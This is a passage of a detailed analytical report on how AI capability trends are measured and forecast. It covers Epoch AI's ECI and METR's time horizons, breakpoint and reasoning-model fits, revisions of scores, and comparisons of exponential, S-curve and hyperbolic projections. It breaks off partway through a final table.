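OpenAI sells some models in a standard version and a more expensive Pro version, which uses more computation for each answer. It released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro 84 days later. The table lists four ways to measure the annual rate of progress between the two dates, with rates from the mid-2026 and September editions of Epoch AI's ECI.

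| Comparison | Gain, mid-2026 (points) | Points a year, mid-2026 | Points a year, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.47 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.19 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 | 1.50 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.16 | 18.1 | 22.8 |

The first two rows compare matching versions, while the last two mix progress over time with the difference between the standard and Pro versions, which is between one and two points in the mid-2026 table. Over 84 days, a one-point difference in the gain changes the annual rate by more than four points. In the mid-2026 table, the fastest rate is nearly three times the slowest.

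Even the matched comparisons are unreliable over so short a period. Epoch re-estimated the index between the two editions, which raised the GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 rate from 10.7 to 13.8 points a year. The gain of 2.47 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In the mid-2026 table, the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 153.7 to 163.8.

A similar mismatch can affect a longer series. Epoch's table has no Pro version of o1, so OpenAI's record in December 2024 belongs to the standard model. By 2026, Pro versions set most of the company's records. Scores for the record-setters from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, including other companies' models, rise by 13.6 points a year. Over the same dates, scores for OpenAI's main standard models (o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) rise by only 11.0 points a year.

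Removing OpenAI's Pro versions from the whole frontier series, and adding the standard models that then set records, lowers the slope since September 2024 from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. The effect is smaller because the series still ends with Claude Fable 5, which has no Pro version in the table.

A series meant to show the best available AI should include the Pro versions, because customers can use them. An estimate of how fast models improve at a similar level of computation should compare them only with earlier Pro versions.

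### Open-weight and trailing models

Adding weaker models to a frontier series lowers the fitted line. It also flattens the slope if those models come near the end of the series, as happened with gpt-oss-120b, and steepens it if they come near the beginning.

On METR's first suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 165 days with all 29 models and 174 days with only the 13 record-setters, so including the weaker models makes progress look faster. This is due to two early models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2-72B (June 2024) and Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) have horizons of 2.2 and 5.2 minutes, when the best models had reached about 9 and 22 minutes. Without these two, the doubling time for the remaining 27 models is 178 days, longer than for the record-setters.

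Adding every model would distort the ECI trend much more. Epoch AI's September table includes many small models from 2023, and the weakest scores 54 points, 72 below GPT-4. The weakest model from 2026 scores 142, about 20 points below the best. A line through all the models would therefore be much steeper than the frontier line, partly because weak models improved and partly because the table includes few small models from 2026.

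A separate line for open-weight models avoids this mixing, but its slope depends heavily on the start date. The open-weight records from September 2024 to June 2026 rise by about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as the frontier. From January 2025, they rise by about 9 points a year, against 14.6 for the frontier series, in which every model is closed. The later start leaves out a 6.6-point jump by the Chinese company DeepSeek, from DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 25 days later.

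The slope also depends on the end date. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which scored 5.3 points above the previous open-weight record. Including it raises the slope since January 2025 from about 9 to 10.4 points a year. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the frontier when DeepSeek-R1 came out and 10.5 points behind in mid-June 2026, so an analyst who stopped then would have reported that open-weight models were falling steadily behind. Kimi K3 cut the gap to about 5 points.

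METR's newer results are not enough to tell whether open-weight models are falling behind on the time horizon. When METR moved to its second task suite, it skipped some models that had been far from the frontier, so there are too few trailing models to fit a separate trend.

METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. As of its May 2026 update, it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 had a higher ECI score than any earlier model, so METR's frontier series may be missing a record. A later model could then count as a record-setter without being better than GPT-5.5.

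### Choosing models for a question

The frontier series is the natural choice for forecasting what the most capable AI will be able to do, including the most dangerous uses, because it follows the best model regardless of which company makes it. Analysts should check it against the daily best and the named releases, especially when the fitting window is short or companies have begun to release models more often.

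Named releases suit comparisons between generations of a product. Epoch AI, for example, compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A series from one company can also show whether that company's own research has sped up. In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to estimate its acceleration from its own models alone or include other laboratories' models too. A one-company series is a poor guide to the whole field, since the company may lose the lead or catch up after a weak period.

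The GPT-only fit was meant to project AI capabilities in general, but the frontier series would have been better for that. A projection of OpenAI's progress alone would have needed to include the o-series. The long window kept the error small, but with data since 2023, the same filter would have made the projection for 2030 less than half as large as one from a fit to all models.

Open-weight records matter most for questions about access. A government that wants to know when anyone with enough computing power will have access to a dangerous capability needs the open-weight trend line as well as the frontier one. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't restrict or withdraw it the way they could a closed model.

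## The change of slope in 2024 and the arrival of reasoning models

The best score on the ECI rose nearly twice as fast after early 2024 as before, so a single trend line through the whole series fits neither period well. The change came at about the time AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers train such models with heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A forecast based on the recent slope depends on what caused the faster growth and whether it will last.

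### Two connected lines

Epoch AI dated the change using data from December 2021 to December 2025, a period in which 17 models set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, T:

ECI = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before T and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for T, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. For each date, it found the values of a, b and c that minimized the sum of squared residuals. It then chose the date with the lowest sum, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

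Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. The AIC favoured two slopes by 13.5 to 1, but with only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction lowers those odds to about 4 to 1. Epoch also refitted the lines to resampled data and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain.

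The same 17 scores only weakly determine the date of the break. In a refit, the sum of squared residuals is 237 for a single line and 138 for the best pair of lines. If the break is fixed at 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the sum is 159, only 15% higher than with the best date, and the slope ratio is again 1.85.

The ratio depends much more on the oldest models. Four of the 17 records date from December 2021 to March 2022, and Epoch had to relax its usual data requirements to include models from that period. Without those four, the series starts with GPT-4, which no model clearly beat for a year. With the break still at 8 April 2024, the earlier slope falls from 8.3 to 2.7 points a year, and the slope ratio rises to 6. Epoch reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 data. In this refit, the acceleration remains, but its size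 changes substantially.

Epoch found a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizon, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Such an increase would shorten a doubling time from seven months to five.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

In September 2026 Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. A line through the record-setting models rises by 14 points a year for the reasoning group and 6 points a year for the non-reasoning group.

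The two lines do not have to meet, so this method can show a level shift as well as a change of slope. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4, which accounts for 58% of the sum of squared distances from the average date. Non-reasoning records rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning slope is 10.8 points a year. The table compares this result with the other fits.

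| Fit | Earlier or non-reasoning slope (points a year) | Later or reasoning slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected lines, records since December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Same, with the break fixed at 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.85 |
| Connected lines, records since GPT-4, break on 8 April 2024 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| Separate lines by model type | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
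| Same, without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

Estimates of the later slope range from 14 to 17 points a year, while estimates of the earlier slope range from under 3 to nearly 11. Estimates of how much progress sped up therefore differ mostly because of the earlier slope.

### Eight curves tested on later data

A curve with more parameters can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore compared eight curves by their out-of-sample error. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and indices built from several mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks.

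| Curve | Formula or rule | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for each model type | Possible jump and change of rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily rising rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rising rate |
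| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rate that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch restricted the last five curves so that they could not bend downwards. Only two of the eight curves, the reasoning split and the piecewise fit, could have shown a slowdown.

The test imitates forecasting by fitting each curve to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. For the ECI, Epoch started with models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again until the end of the series. Before comparing the curves, it chose as its main criterion the root-mean-square error over the six months after each cutoff, which gives large misses more weight than small ones.

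Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. On these, reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

Epoch gives two possible reasons for the WeirdML result. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to detect a break reliably, so the test may have missed a change of slope.

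Epoch then checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days for the daily series, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns as one of the best-performing curves. In a series of 20 models, a curve can qualify if removing one model puts it ahead. Epoch describes the check as approximate and does not treat it as a formal test.

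Several faster-than-linear curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Over six months, such curves make nearly the same predictions. If one forecast has the ECI rising by a constant 14 points a year, and another starts at that rate but adds 3 points to it each year, they differ by about 0.4 points after six months, well within the error of a single score. After three years they differ by 13.5 points, almost a year of progress at the constant rate. The data also allow few independent tests, because only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026.

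The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. It describes the break better than the other curves do, but it would not have predicted the break. In August 2024 no reasoning models had been released, so nobody outside the companies could have fitted a line to them.

### How soon a doubled slope would show

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect such a change. The simulated models' capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fitted two connected lines to the models that set new capability records, and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a set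 threshold.

When every model accelerated and the noise was at baseline, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. The method detected the change 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The noise is random variation in the models' capability. The paper's example is a standard deviation of 0.05 units, which is about 1.2 points on the present ECI scale, or a month of progress. Real scores can be less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for instance, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much noise, detection would probably take longer than two to three months.

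False alarms are a bigger problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the settings. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the slope has doubled, and that the method detects every real doubling. After an alarm, the probability of a doubling would be only 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

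On real benchmark data, the same method found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it would not have flagged the 2024 acceleration even with more than a year of later data. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

### A break before the first reasoning model

Both estimates place the break in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini, which makes it harder to argue that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Even Epoch's 90% interval ends before that release, on 19 August 2024.

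Connected lines tend to date a change of slope too early when scores also jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, a fit that allows no jump has to start the steeper line sooner to reach the higher scores. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show this effect. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. Epoch also used connected lines to calculate the interval for the breakpoint, so the interval has the same weakness.

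Two unconnected lines that switch on 12 September 2024 fit the 17 records in Epoch's first analysis slightly better than the best connected pair, with a sum of squared residuals of 133 instead of 138. The slope is 8.3 points a year before the switch and 13.5 after it, with a jump of 4.7 points between the lines. The acceleration is smaller than in the connected fit, with a slope ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.85, because the jump accounts for part of the rise.

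A dating problem in the first analysis also made the break look slightly earlier. That dataset has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores only 127.2, and a version from late September scores 132.7. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the mid-2024 record-setter moves the best breakpoint from April to early May.

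Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the year to February 2025, compared with 6 points a year on Epoch's line, and several of them came out before o1-preview. Reasoning models may still have contributed to the later part of this rise. Epoch AI points out that companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the two types are not sharply divided. But the models from the first half of 2024 suggest that some of the recovery from the flat year after GPT-4 had other causes. So although the date of the break is only weak evidence against reasoning models as a cause, they are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

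### Whether the faster growth will last

The reasoning line was 4.7 points above the extended non-reasoning line in September 2024 and 18 points above it in June 2026. Leaving out GPT-4 makes the non-reasoning line steeper, but the gap still more than doubled, from about 5 to 11 points. A single level shift, in which scores jump once and then rise at the old rate, would have kept the gap constant, so it cannot account for the data. However, a series of smaller jumps, each from a new training method, would look much like a steeper line.

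A lasting change of slope fits the data better so far. In Epoch's September data, record scores rise by 14.1 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 16.7 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The growth rate had not fallen by June 2026, but 21 months of data are weak evidence about the next five years.

The faster growth could also be a temporary effect of shifting compute towards reinforcement learning. If a company raises its reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of the compute it uses for pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text), reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold while the total only about doubles. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total, its compute can't grow much faster than the total does. Progress that depended on the rapid shift would then slow down.

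Notes in Epoch AI's dataset suggest that the shift towards reinforcement learning was fast. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computation as pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between 10% and 100%, and it assumes that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Total computing power grows more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

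These figures make a later slowdown plausible but do not show when it would start. The estimates are rough, and better methods could keep raising scores after the share stops growing. The steady slope up to June 2026 is also consistent with a temporary boost, since the slope would fall only after the shift was complete.

The acceleration may also be real but narrow, or partly an artefact of the benchmarks. The three measures that sped up in Epoch's study consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The WeirdML result suggests that the same may be true even of some programming tasks.

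Ho and colleagues looked for a related distortion, in which developers optimise for particular benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that major AI companies had reported in their publications and once from benchmarks that none of them had reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large distortion, but the test compared average levels, not growth rates. It also could not detect training that improved mathematics and programming in general, because such training would raise scores on both sets of benchmarks.

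Separate indices for each field give a more direct view. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. A model can thus set a record on the general index mainly because of its score in one field, and forecasts for work outside mathematics and programming need separate evidence that progress sped up there too.

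### Revised scores and the November 2026 record

Each new edition of the ECI can change the old scores. The table compares scores from Epoch's first breakpoint analysis with those of September 2026. Some of the changes may have occurred because the first analysis included extra pre-2023 models.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
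| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 126.5 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Most revisions to frontier models' scores are about a point or less, but they can still reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier data and slightly behind it in the later data. For the same eight records, o1-mini through Gemini 3 Pro, the revisions also lower the slope from 13.5 to 12.6 points a year.

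In November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

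Astra's published score nevertheless rose from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 in the November edition. Claude Fable 5.1 had already risen from 164 to 166 by October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched it. An analyst who took Astra's score from the earlier edition and a newer model's score from the later one would overstate the gain between them by three points.

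The latest record in these sources is 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. That is five points above Astra's score in the same edition. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the record may not have lasted long.

Epoch's September trend line, extended to 9 November, reaches about 168, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval is about 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of that interval. Adding it to the September data would raise the slope since September 2024 from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year.

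Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. If the next few records fall back towards the old line, Fable 5.2 was an unusually strong release or its score was too high. If they stay well above it, the series may need a second breakpoint. Simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that even a doubled slope would take at least two to three months of further releases to detect.

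## Exponential or S-curve: one series, opposite forecasts

The projections from METR's data so far assume that the time horizon will keep growing exponentially, but other curves fit the same data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons. Its midpoint, where growth in minutes per year peaks, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. They still consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract gives the same aim.

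### A base component and a reasoning component

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The June 2025 midpoint comes from the simpler of their two analyses, a single logistic curve:

horizon = K · σ(r · (t − m))

K is the ceiling, m the midpoint and r the early growth rate.

Their second analysis splits capability into two components. The base component B comes from pre-training and other training that doesn't target reasoning, and the reasoning component R comes from reasoning training:

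horizon = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

For a model without reasoning, the R term is zero. The components multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes, or link functions, for B and R: an S-curve, an exponential and a B-spline (a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces).

If both components are S-curves, the base component reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. On this reading, gains from larger models and more data were fading just as reasoning became the main source of progress, and gains from reasoning will fade too. The projected horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough of similar size arrives.

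The forecast levels off because the model uses S-curves, which cap the horizon at γ₁(1 + γ₂). The data only affect how high that cap is and when growth approaches it. The paper also proves that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last midpoint. But the percentage growth of such a product can only fall over time, and the growth of METR's horizon sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up only because its formula includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out.

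Neither component's midpoint is visible in the data. From December 2024, almost all the models on the list are reasoning models, which show only the product of B and R. The reasoning midpoint falls more than six months after the last model in the fit. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for either midpoint, or for the midpoint of the single curve.

### What the reported errors measure

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons used to fit them. The square root of that figure gives a typical error in minutes.

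| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | Individual task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, B-splines | Individual task results | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | Individual task results | 2,875 | 54 |

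Only the single S-curve was chosen to make this error small. The two-component exponential in the last row becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have had an error of about 340. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to task results instead of minimizing this error. The figure is therefore weak evidence on whether growth is exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more parameters than METR's, which lowers the error on the data used for fitting.

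An error measured in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 162 minutes, and a 20% miss on it adds about 1,050 to the sum of squares. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add only 29. Refitting the S-curve to the same models' horizons from METR's first task suite gives almost the same midpoint, an error of 28, and a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The refitted curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds, though METR measured 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second.

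An exponential fitted to minimize error in minutes has an error of about 93, so most of the gap between 27 and 340 comes from the fitting criterion. The S-curve still fits these 15 models better, though it has three parameters to the exponential's two.

The criterion also helps explain why Kwa and colleagues reported a midpoint far in the future when they tried an S-curve in their original paper. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve can only bend downwards, but METR's series bends upwards. Any ceiling therefore worsens a logistic fit to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons, so the fit has no finite midpoint.

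### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Even with an agreed criterion, early data say little about a ceiling. Let H be a logistic curve and E the exponential that it follows at the start:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) and E(t) = K · e^(r(t − m))

Dividing one by the other gives an exact relation:

H = E · (1 − H/K)

The S-curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below, or one doubling, at the midpoint. METR (2026) puts the usual error of a horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models, so a single score at the midpoint would not be enough to reliably tell the two curves apart.

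The exponential can also be written as E = (K · e^(−rm)) · e^(rt), where the ceiling K and the midpoint m appear only together, in the first bracket. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves E unchanged. Early data can determine the growth rate r and the value of the bracket, but many pairs of K and m give that value.

In the invented example below, the horizon starts at 4 minutes and initially doubles every six months. All horizons are in minutes.

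| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 6,400 | S-curve with a ceiling of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 63 | 58 |
| 3 | 256 | 246 | 183 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 883 | 394 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 2,498 | 554 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 4,602 | 616 |

The exponential and the two S-curves stay within 9% of one another for the first two years, although one S-curve's ceiling is ten times the other's and the exponential has no ceiling. By year 6, the exponential is 27 times as high as the lower S-curve. The lower S-curve reaches its midpoint after 3.7 years, so an analyst with two years of data would have to predict the slowdown from differences far smaller than the measurement error.

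A bend in the trend might also come from the tasks rather than the AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than those in METR's suite need not get harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones. If difficulty rose steeply with human time among the longest tasks, the measured horizon would level off even while the models' underlying ability grew steadily. If difficulty barely rose, the horizon would increase rapidly.

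### Refitting with one model fewer or one more

Leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max moves the midpoint of the refitted S-curve from early June to about September or October 2025 and raises the ceiling to more than five hours. Without that model, midpoints from July to November fit about equally well, and the squared error of a plain exponential is only about 15% higher than that of the best S-curve. The claim that the midpoint had clearly passed therefore depends largely on one model at the end of the series.

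Adding a model has a larger effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's January table, published before the paper, lists Opus 4.5's horizon on the first suite as 289 minutes, well above the S-curve's ceiling of about 210 minutes. Its interval starts at 109 minutes, so this score alone does not rule out the curve. But once the fit includes Opus 4.5, the midpoint could be almost anywhere from November 2025 onwards. S-curves with these later midpoints and the exponential all have squared errors within 3% of one another, while a midpoint in June 2025 gives an error about a quarter larger.

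### The projection and later models

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cautions against taking that number literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they take people. The estimate also comes from the second task suite, which gave GPT-5 a 55% longer horizon than the first. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same 55% puts it at about 5.4 hours, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

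The two-component projection was also too low. It is similar to METR's exponential, fitted to the same 15 models, up to 3 July 2026, when the exponential reaches about 4.7 hours. Opus 4.6 passed that level five months earlier. The later models are therefore evidence against the timing of the S-curve and equally against the exponential fitted to models since 2019. They don't show that growth will stay exponential, and they can't show whether it has slowed since, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

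*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) presents the paper as the leading example of people expecting a trend to flatten too soon, alongside United Nations projections of birth rates and forecasts of solar power. When the causes of a trend are not well understood, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then s / (T + s). Counting AI's growth from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

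That figure has the same weakness as a fitted slope, because it depends on the start date. Under the essay's reasoning, T starts at the last change in the trend. If that was the acceleration of early 2024, T is about two years and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The law also gives no direction for the change, so growth could slow down or speed up.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

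*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses one statistical model to compare several curves. The model is based on item response theory, the method behind the ECI, and estimates abilities, task difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. The data are task results for models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

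Average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need, but each task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. One standard deviation of this variation equals a 4.7-fold difference in task length. AI ability follows a chosen trajectory over time, and each model can lie above or below it.

The author tried four trajectories for ability. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means it grows faster than that. A power law can be slower or faster than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. The table lists the mean dates at which the 50% horizon passes two thresholds, with 95% intervals. One threshold, 125 years, comes from the AI Futures forecasters, who used it for an AI that could automate coding.

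| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's 131 days. It still reaches a one-month time horizon about a year later than METR's doubling time implies, apparently because the post counts all the hours in a month, while METR counts only 167 working hours.

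All four trajectories fit almost equally well. The author compared them by how much probability they gave to results left out of the fit, and the total log scores differed by at most about six points. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four. Because the data don't distinguish between the trajectories, the forecast depends on which one an analyst thought likely beforehand. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author notes, because the model treats the human times as exactly known.

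Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the second suite's data omit the models from 2019 to 2022, and guessed that over the whole period a line or a power law slightly steeper than exponential would fit best. The author then added the older models, but the scores still differed by at most about three points. The longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later allowed for errors in the human times and fitted two connected lines, with a break in early 2024. When he combined this fit with a single line to get the best predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

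The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks pull down the success rate at any given length. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already reflects most of this effect because METR fits it to all tasks, including the hard ones. The post's author withdrew the statement that METR's figure describes only tasks of typical difficulty.

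Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post's figures are so low because it treats guessed human times like measured ones. He had heard that, among tasks with both a guessed and a measured time, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, and that more complex models are unlikely to move results outside the published intervals.

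The dispute affects estimates of current ability more than the trend. Using the post's much shorter 80% horizons delays its forecasts by about 0.9 years on the steeper curves and 1.7 years on the linear one, because it lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The choice of curve can determine whether a forecast reaches a threshold within a few years or never.

### Curves that reach infinity

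Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but not a way to predict when. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does.

The author of *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, written after the release of GPT-5, tried to find the date with a hyperbolic curve:

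horizon = A / (t_c − t)^q

The horizon becomes infinite at t_c, and q sets how abruptly this happens. When both curves are fitted to the horizons, the exponential fits better, with a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The hyperbola initially seemed to fit much better because the author had fitted it to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both by their error on the horizons. A reader, gjm, pointed this out, and the author accepted the correction. The comparison between the S-curve and METR's exponential has the same mismatch.

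| q | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
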